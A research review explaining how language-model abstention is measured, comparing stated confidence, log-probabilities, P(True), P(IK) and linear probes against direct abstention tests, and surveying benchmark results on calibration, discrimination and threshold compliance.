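# Stated confidence and linear probes as measures of when a language model should abstain

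## What abstention, confidence and self-knowledge mean, and how each is measured

In research on language models, abstention means declining to answer, either by replying "I don't know" or by picking an option not to answer where the question offers one. Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader who cannot check the answers benefits a good deal from a model that declines when it is likely enough to be wrong. The direct way to test whether a model does this is to give it a real chance to decline and record which questions it declines. Researchers often use a substitute. Some ask the model how confident it is in its answer, and others train a simple classifier on the numbers the model computes internally to predict which answers are right. Neither method observes whether the model declines, and either can give a misleading picture of when it does.

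One example shows why abstention, confidence and self-knowledge have to be distinguished. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

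The question has an answer, and the model's answers were incorrect. Nobody asked the model how likely it thought each date was to be correct. It gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that no one date stood out, but this is an inference from its answers alone. The prompt invited the model to decline, but it did not.

Recognizing that a question has no answer is a different skill from recognizing that one doesn't know the answer, and experiments easily conflate the two. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates them by using only questions with verifiable answers, and also excludes refusals made for safety reasons. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) separates them less cleanly. Its prompt told models that some multiple-choice questions might have no correct option, although every question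 had one, so a model that declined to answer may have doubted either its own answer or the question.

When a model declines, it also withholds the answer that would have been graded. Zong and colleagues therefore require a best guess after each abstention, which shows whether the model was right to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) instead collects an answer to every question under a separate prompt that forbids abstaining. However, a model may give different answers under different prompts, and Moon found that accounting for this changed some comparisons.

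### When declining pays

How likely an answer must be to be wrong before a system should abstain depends on how serious an error would be. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the optimal rule for pattern-recognition systems that may reject a case instead of classifying it. As summarized in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000), the system finds the most probable class, accepts it if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the case. The probability of the most probable class is also the probability that the classification is correct, so the rule rejects the cases most likely to be wrong.

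Suppose a language model scores 1 for a correct answer, loses L points for a wrong one and scores 0 for declining. If its answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so the model should answer above that threshold and decline below it. Setting the penalty to L = t/(1 − t) puts the break-even point at a chosen threshold t, and the expected score for answering becomes (p − t)/(1 − t).

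At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives 2.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. An answer with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should give it. The penalty rises quickly with stricter thresholds, reaching 9 points at t = 0.9.

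Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring rule alongside each question. Their preferred wording gives 1 for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for an error. This creates the same incentives on another scale, since answering now has an expected score of p and declining scores t. Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0, where a guess can never score lower than an abstention. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors.

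The rule requires only that a confidence estimate fall on the correct side of the threshold, not that it be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8. Once the probability is known to be above that, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. However, Chow proved the rule optimal only for probabilities that are known exactly. Fumera and colleagues give a two-class example in which the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other, so no single threshold produces the best decisions. A language model that is overconfident about sport and underconfident about chemistry would presumably have the same problem.

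A model can also have good estimates and fail to act on them. According to Moon, complying with a stated threshold requires that declining be an available reply, that the model compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and that it have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. A high abstention rate shows only that declining was available. Varying the threshold t allows a stricter test. If its beliefs stay fixed, a model that follows the rule cannot decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, and its coverage, the share of questions it answers, cannot rise as t rises. A model may pass both checks without following the rule.

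### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two quite different ways, and abstention depends on both.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. Kalai and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. An ECE of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

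Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. It should answer every question at t = 0.5 and decline every question at t = 0.75. Its confidence doesn't help to choose which questions to decline at any threshold.

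A second imaginary model is also right on 60 questions in 100. Its stated confidence is 90% on half of the questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other half, of which it gets 15 right. It too is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is about 0.81. At t = 0.75 it answers only the first half and scores 45 − 5 × 3 = 30 points, while the model whose stated confidence is always 60% scores 0.

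The opposite failure, good ranking with poor calibration, matters more for the rest of this report. A model that gives 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong has a perfect AUROC of 1. Someone with the answer key could find that a cutoff of 97% separates the right answers from the wrong ones. But if the model abstains only when its confidence is below a stated threshold of 75%, it answers every question, including those it gets wrong. Rescaling confidence can fix the calibration without improving the ranking. Kumaran and colleagues note that one such method, temperature scaling, lowers ECE and leaves AUROC unchanged. The person doing the rescaling supplies the information it uses about which answers were right.

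Some papers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A lower score is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

### The signals

Log-probability confidence is based on the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step as it produces text. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option's number or letter can serve as a confidence score. Kumaran and colleagues turned SimpleQA into four-option questions, read the probabilities immediately after the word "Answer:", and rescaled them using 1,000 other questions. They read the probabilities before offering any option to abstain, so that the offer could not affect them. Free-text answers are harder to score because the probability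 of a correct answer is split among its many phrasings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities. Zong and colleagues could compute the score for an open Llama model, but not for the two commercial models they tested.

Stated confidence, which many papers call verbal or verbalised confidence, is what the model says when someone asks how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon asks for a number from 0 to 100 in a second turn. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its earlier answer and had it choose among ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. This works with any model that can hold a conversation, but the reply is more text from the same model and may not match whatever governs its decision to answer. Zong and colleagues treat the number as a signal to test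 and explicitly do not assume that it is a faithful readout.

P(True) falls between the two. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models of up to 52 billion parameters, which are small and old by present standards. The model first answers a question. It is then shown that answer as a proposed answer, with the options "True" and "False", and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores tended to be near 50% and were poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved the calibration, and showing the model several of its own alternative answers also helped. Answers with P(True) above one half were then substantially more accurate than the model's answers overall. Although the name suggests a probability of being correct, Moon treats raw P(True) as a score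 that becomes one only after someone recalibrates it on questions with known answers.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is estimated from the question alone, before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then attached an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. On arithmetic, it ranked questions well but was poorly calibrated. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data raised the arithmetic AUROC only to 0.99, but cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042.

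Even the target of P(IK) is not quite knowledge, because a model can be right by chance. In a counterexample that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 picks numbers at random and is right about three times in four. Some later work uses the name P(IK) for a different method. Moon, for example, asks the model whether it knows the answer and takes the probability of "Yes" as P(IK), with no training.

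A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a label from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers choose the label, such as whether the answer is correct, and train the probe without changing the model's own weights. Kumaran and colleagues decoded activations at the last token before the answer to see whether they held information about confidence that the model's outputs did not show. Because a probe can find information that never reaches the output, its success does not show whether anything else in the model uses that information. The model also has no access to the probe.

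### From predicting errors to self-knowledge

Most studies score these signals against correctness. Readers, and sometimes the researchers, then cite the scores as evidence for the further claim that the model knows what it knows, or that it will decline when it should. For example, Kadavath and colleagues write early in their paper that a model that gives calibrated answers about whether it knows something "must know something about what it knows". But they allow in a footnote that a model trained to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, might be learning how hard a question is in general.

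A teacher who has marked a pupil's old exams may predict very well which questions the pupil will get wrong next time. Those predictions show what the teacher knows, but not whether the pupil feels any doubt or would leave a question blank. In the sense that matters for abstention, a model has self-knowledge when it has information about how likely it is to be correct and can use that information in its own behaviour. Zong and colleagues describe these two parts with terms from psychology, using "monitoring" for assessing one's own knowledge and "control" for acting on the assessment.

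Evidence about stated confidence or a probe therefore has to answer three questions:

1. Does the signal predict correctness? AUROC against graded answers tests the ranking, and ECE tests whether the numbers can be taken at face value.
2. Does it predict refusal? This needs a record of what the model declined when it had the chance. AUROC works here too, with "declined" and "answered" as the labels in place of "wrong" and "right".
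3. Does the model use it? Correlation cannot settle this. The experimenter has to change the signal inside the model and see whether the model's refusals change with it.

A model's confidence can predict its refusals without causing them. For example, obscure questions may lower its confidence and separately trigger a learned habit of declining such questions. Kumaran and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for each question's difficulty, estimated from 20 runs of GPT-4o, and for measures of its wording and topic. They also used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs. They added a direction meant to raise or lower the model's confidence and counted how often it then declined to answer.

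## Measuring abstention directly

Researchers who measure abstention directly must first decide how a model may decline and which questions it should decline. Some use unanswerable questions, so declining is always right. Others use ordinary factual questions and either assign a score to declining or let the model pass a question to a teammate. All these designs observe the behaviour itself, but it depends heavily on how the prompt offers the chance to decline.

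### Questions with no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets. These include questions whose answers are unknown, subjective or out of date, and questions that omit a necessary detail or rest on a false premise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page reports recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention that the model declines to answer. Precision is the share of its abstentions that are on such questions, and F1 combines the two. A model that declines every question has perfect recall but poor precision.

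Larger models did little better than smaller ones at abstaining. Fine-tuning models to reason before answering made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models get explicit training. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to use it to abstain explicitly.

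A model that has learned to recognize defective questions could do well on these tests and still make up a person's birthday when it doesn't know the date.

### Giving credit for declining

Whether a model should decline an answerable question depends on what that model knows. A benchmark can account for this in its scoring. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), created for the testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A correct answer raises the score, a wrong answer lowers it by the same amount and declining leaves it unchanged, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones.

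When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the high rankings of Anthropic's models to their few wrong guesses, and those of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to higher accuracy.

Frontier models now do far better. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a revised version with 3,000 questions, which leaves out those that had become too easy. Its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, and most models score lower on it. Even so, at the start of November 2026 the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

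Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score was 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. That is roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly, a share Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was only 11%, which, combined with its net score, implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. It came first because it gave far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1, even though it also gave fewer correct ones.

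A low hallucination rate can also come from excessive caution, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The figures don't show how many of the declined questions a model would have answered correctly. Because the scoring never changes, they also don't show whether a model would decline more often if errors were penalized more heavily.

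### Stating the threshold

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose can test this, because the same question can appear with different thresholds. They gave four frontier models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with the threshold t set at 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, stating the penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models also abstained more as t rose.

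However, they didn't abstain nearly enough. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The scores Moon quotes for t = 0.9 range from −1.01 for Claude Opus 4.5 to −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro.

If a model answers a share c of the questions (its coverage) and gets a share a of those right, its average score is c(a − t)/(1 − t). The sign depends only on whether a is above t. At t = 0.9, a negative score therefore means that fewer than 90% of the model's answers were right, and Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 means that at most 75% of its answers were right, since c cannot be more than 1.

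With the rule stated, all four models scored higher at every penalty when they answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. Their outputs thus contained evidence of error that the models didn't use when they answered only once.

### Handing the question on

A model that declines more at higher thresholds may be responding only to how hard a question looks, and not to any information about its own knowledge. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with games based on experiments in which animals can opt out of a trial.

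In the Delegate Game, the model either answers a question or passes it to an imaginary teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions and which of them the teammate got right. This record implies a threshold for answering, which the prompt doesn't state. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should keep a question only if its own chance of being right is above 60%.

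Ackerman first gave each model the questions without the option to delegate. The main measure is the partial correlation between answering a question correctly in that first test and choosing to answer it rather than delegate it in the game, after removing the influence of surface cues such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. A value of 0 means that the model's decisions are unrelated to its accuracy once those cues are accounted for, and the maximum is 1. Across 17 models and four sets of factual and scientific questions, the highest value was 0.3. Few models showed an effect on all four sets, though newer models generally did better than older ones.

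This test is demanding because a model can be confident and wrong. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman also used the entropy of the first answer, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and low when it puts most of its probability on one. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

The practical benefit was small. A model that delegates well should make the team more accurate than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 8.6 points on SimpleQA.

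Some of the shortfall had little to do with knowledge. Several models were very reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering. Several models also delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. Ackerman asked the models what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right. Together with the other surface cues, these estimates often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' own earlier results did.

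Ackerman also tried a simpler "Pass Game" with no teammate, in which the model could pass or answer, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. The models' decisions followed apparent difficulty more closely in this game than in the Delegate Game. Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were. In most cases, their ratings followed surface cues more closely than their delegation decisions did, and entropy less closely. For these models, stated confidence was a poorer guide to internal uncertainty than a choice with something at stake.

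In the Delegate Game, the option to delegate competes directly with the possible answers for the model's next token, so a model might delegate whenever no answer has a high probability, without assessing anything. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect was weaker but generally remained.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests a related ability, whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and has to give a different one. Many models changed their answers more often than after a neutral request to choose again, but at best about half as often as they should have.

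### Wording against threshold

Moon measured how much of a model's abstention comes from the stated threshold and how much from the prompt's wording. The main experiment covered 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages in the post-training of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. It used 1,000 short-answer questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects.

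Each prompt stated Kalai and colleagues' rule with its threshold. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints on those 500 questions.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

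At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. It had a large effect even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the penalty for an error nine times as large, which should increase abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

Other changes of wording also affected the abstention rate. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to rates of 35% and 10%, and a version with point penalties led to 24%. Asking the model to keep its reply to a few words lowered the rate to 9%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, without giving a threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

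With the extra line, abstention may have stayed flat at the higher threshold because it was already at 93%. Without the line, it had plenty of room to rise but still fell. Moon also reports that four other open models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the higher threshold raised those rates by at most 3.4 points.

Other experiments suggest that the problem is common but not universal. According to Moon's summary, RiskEval, a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, found that abstention barely changed with the stated penalty. Moon also reports that Kumaran and colleagues found that large models did respond to the threshold but departed from the rule, with GPT-4o declining 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also responded in the right direction. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*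 (2026) presents a training method that teaches models to adapt their decisions to a target stated in the prompt.

### Checking each question across thresholds

An average rate can hide contradictory decisions about individual questions. Moon therefore followed each question through five thresholds: 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A model that follows the rule and assigns its answer an 80% chance of being right answers at 0.5 and 0.75 and declines at the other three. A model that declines a question at 0.75 but answers it at 0.9 is not applying the rule to any fixed probability.

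Without the "I abstain" line, the share of questions with decisions that no fixed belief could explain ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints and averaged 13.5%. It was 30% to 40% for the three OLMo 3 checkpoints and no more than 9% for any other.

These shares are not simply error rates because, as Moon points out, the stated threshold might itself change how likely the model considers its answer to be right. Close decisions may also vary arbitrarily between replies. In a separate test, Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions at the same threshold. The final OLMo 3 checkpoint made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions.

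With the "I abstain" line, every checkpoint made inconsistent decisions on at most 7.6% of questions across the three thresholds Moon tried. But the models declined nearly every question at every threshold, and a model that always declines would have no inconsistent decisions.

### Telling the model its chance of being right

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of its own accuracy. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. Moon calls the test a "probe", but it is a prompt, not a linear probe.

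The prompt contains a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability that this answer is correct, and the scoring rule. The model then chooses between giving the answer and abstaining. Moon used 50 questions and seven stated probabilities from 20% to 95%, and recorded the probability the model assigned to giving the answer.

If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. At 20% it should abstain at both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer at both. Moon's score is the drop in the probability of answering between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 in cases where the right decision changes, minus the drop in cases where it stays the same. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model whose decisions shift gradually around the correct thresholds would also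 score below 1, but still about 0.22 even if the shift were fairly gradual.

Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 may not have treated the stated probability as accurate, since they gave about as much weight to their own P(True) for the answer. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability but made little use of the threshold. Its final checkpoint became more likely to answer than to abstain at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold t was 0.5, and at only 68% when t was 0.9. The models did better, with an average score of 0.182, when the prompt described a quiz without including a real question or answer.

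Two larger models handled the supplied probability much better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions. When they had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Being able to compare a given probability with a threshold was evidently not enough to make them abstain much more often when the threshold rose.

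### Which questions the model declines

An abstention rate depends on which questions a model can answer, how readily it guesses, and how the prompt is worded. Under the same rule at t = 0.75, the final OLMo 3 checkpoint declined 70% of the questions and the final Tulu 3 checkpoint declined 5%. Both scored below zero. The rates alone don't show which checkpoint better distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't.

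Comparing policies at matched coverage, where each answers the same number of questions, removes the difference in willingness to guess. Suppose a model declines 40 questions out of 100, and 12 of the answers it withheld would have been right. Suppose also that if it had declined the 40 questions with the lowest scores on another signal, such as P(True), only 8 of the withheld answers would have been right. The signal is then a better basis for choosing which questions to decline than the model's own decisions. Moon divides the difference by the number of questions declined, here 4/40 = 0.1, and calls the result selection regret.

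Without the "I abstain" line, selection regret against P(True) averaged 0.068, so the models withheld about seven more correct answers per 100 abstentions than P(True) would have. This result is fragile, because regret ranged from −0.290 to 0.188 between checkpoints, and the average fell to 0.013 when Moon kept only questions where the model gave the same answer with no rule and when told never to abstain. Against P(IK), the model's prompted estimate of whether it knows the answer, regret averaged −0.059. The models' own decisions were therefore slightly better than P(IK), but the difference may be due to chance.

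With the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints answered only 7% to 9% of the questions, whatever the threshold. Their best guesses on those questions were right about 85% of the time, compared with 47% for questions picked at random. Choosing the same number of questions by P(True) was not clearly better. The models were good at picking which questions to answer, but at t = 0.5 they could have answered far more. When Moon recalibrated P(True) and applied the threshold from outside the model, 46% of the same questions were answered, with 71% accuracy.

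Counting abstentions requires deciding whether to include hedged replies that never commit to an answer. Without the "I abstain" line, Moon's main grader, a language model, classed about 20% of replies as abstentions, but only 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence. Almost no replies from OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 did so. A program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" therefore found practically no abstentions in those models, and some of Moon's comparisons came out differently when this program did the grading.

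Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, which questions it answers at matched coverage, and how abstentions were counted. This requires several prompts per question and a graded answer to every question the model declined. Stated confidence and linear probes are much more convenient because they give a score for every question, including those the model would decline, and let the researcher choose a threshold afterwards.

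## How accurate stated confidence is, and whether models act on it

Researchers can ask a model for its confidence by adding a sentence or two to the prompt, but they have to decide when to ask, what scale to offer and whether to let the model reason first. These choices affect how accurate the stated confidence is, and some also change how often the model declines to answer.

### Before or after the answer

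Before answering, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve a problem, but afterwards it can judge the particular answer it has written. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence before each attempt should be 60%. After each attempt, its confidence should ideally be high if the answer is one of the six correct ones and low if it is one of the other four.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state two confidence estimates. The training rewarded the first for matching the model's success rate over several attempts, and the second for matching whether the answer just given was right. On kinds of questions not in the training, the 7B model's second estimate only slightly reflected whether its answer was right, averaging 5 percentage points above the first for right answers and 3.6 points below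 it for wrong ones.

The accuracy of the 30B model's stated confidence depended heavily on what training rewarded. When training rewarded only correct answers, the AUROC of its stated confidence on new maths problems was 0.528, close to chance. Rewarding an accurate confidence number before the answer lowered ECE to 0.023 but left AUROC at 0.508, which suggests that the model gave nearly the same number every time. Rewarding both this number and a second one gave an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797 for the second.

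This improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts, about 5% of which the model answered correctly. After training for correct answers alone, its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.942, so its average confidence must have been close to 100%. After training on both numbers, its ECE was still 0.399.

### In the same reply or separately

Moon and Kumaran and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate step, after the answer. Zong and colleagues asked for the answer, the decision whether to give it and the confidence in a single reply, as did Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*

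Asking for a model's confidence and its decision to answer or abstain in a single reply takes less compute, but the request for confidence can change the decision. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from their full prompt, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%. An abstention test that also asks for confidence may therefore measure different behaviour from one that doesn't.

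The best way to obtain a confidence score also varies by model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares the confidence that AI agents state during a task with a score it calls "judge self-confidence". On one set of tasks, judge self-confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than stated confidence for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.959 against 0.943) but a much lower one for Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.682 against 0.922).

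### Numbers, labels and scales

Models asked to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 mostly repeat a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. Because all the answers in that group have the same stated confidence, no cutoff can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

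Dai and Wang then varied the confidence scale and measured the effect with meta-d′, which compares the share of right answers above a confidence cutoff with the share of wrong answers above it. A value of 0 means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised meta-d′ from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scale of 0–5 was worse than 0–100 for every model. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept their replies near the top instead of spreading them over the range, and Gemini's meta-d′ fell to 1.12. On a scale from 3 to 38, 18% of Gemini's replies were clearly outside the range.

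Zong and colleagues found that the scale hardly mattered for GPT-4o mini, whose ECE stayed between 0.38 and 0.41 on scales of 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100. This is compatible with the gain from the 0–20 scale, which is small and concerns discrimination rather than calibration.

Models can still be overconfident when they state their confidence in labels instead of numbers. On the proof-reasoning tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), almost all models were worst calibrated when they labeled their confidence high or very high.

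### Reasoning and difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) compares five reasoning models with six chat models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. In its LifeEval test, the model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability.

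The reasoning models and the chat models guessed about equally well, but the reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Reasoning may not be the cause of the better calibration, because the groups also differ in size and training, and the prompt asked all the models to think step by step.

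Across all the models, confidence changed less with difficulty than accuracy did. For guesses that had to be within one year, average confidence was 34% and the true probability was just under 10%. For guesses within 20 years, confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard–easy effect. This pattern is a problem for abstention because confidence is most inflated on hard questions, which a model most often needs to decline.

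Michael and colleagues also discarded 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", because their plan had no way to score them. That is a small number, but these were the replies closest to abstention.

### How accurate current models are

Studies by Xiong and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues both reported overconfidence in language models in 2023, and it persists. The table below gives figures from three 2026 studies. Dai and Wang used the three sets of questions described above, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used up to 600 questions per model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked a frontier model how likely it was to resolve each of a set of mathematical conjectures, then had it try 87 of them.

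| Model | Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Dai and Wang | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | Dai and Wang | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dai and Wang | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *ConfidenceBench* | 83% | 0.09 | – |
| GPT-5 | *ConfidenceBench* | 77% | 0.07 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *ConfidenceBench* | 76% | 0.07 | – |
| Frontier model | Khaitan and colleagues | 10% | 0.51 | 0.71 |

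The best models are now fairly well calibrated on questions that models mostly get right. On the conjectures, the model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it resolved only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, while stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.092 (lower is better). Its stated probabilities ranked the conjectures better than chance, but the AUROC is imprecise because it depends on only nine successes.

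A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and a 32-billion-parameter model answered the same 300 questions. Gemini answered more of them correctly, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

High-confidence errors are also common in more recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers models from six laboratories. On one version of its task, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, so declining every answer below 80 would have caught only 28% of the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100, while the stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. No model declined to answer, but the scoring offered no benefit for declining.

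### Raising the penalty for errors

Wang and colleagues built RiskEval to test whether models act on the confidence they state. In the prompt, they offer 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining, and a penalty of 0 to 100 points for an error, and they ask for a confidence score. They don't state how confident the model should be before it answers, so it has to work out that a penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence and a penalty of 100 requires 99%.

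They tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and two reasoning models, on three sets of questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has extremely hard expert questions, GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. As the penalty rose, the models' average stated confidence stayed nearly constant, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question.

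GPT-5 nano is an extreme case. On GPQA Diamond, with penalties of 10 or more, its stated confidence averaged 68%, below the required 91%, and its decisions agreed with the threshold rule on only 0.5% of the questions. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

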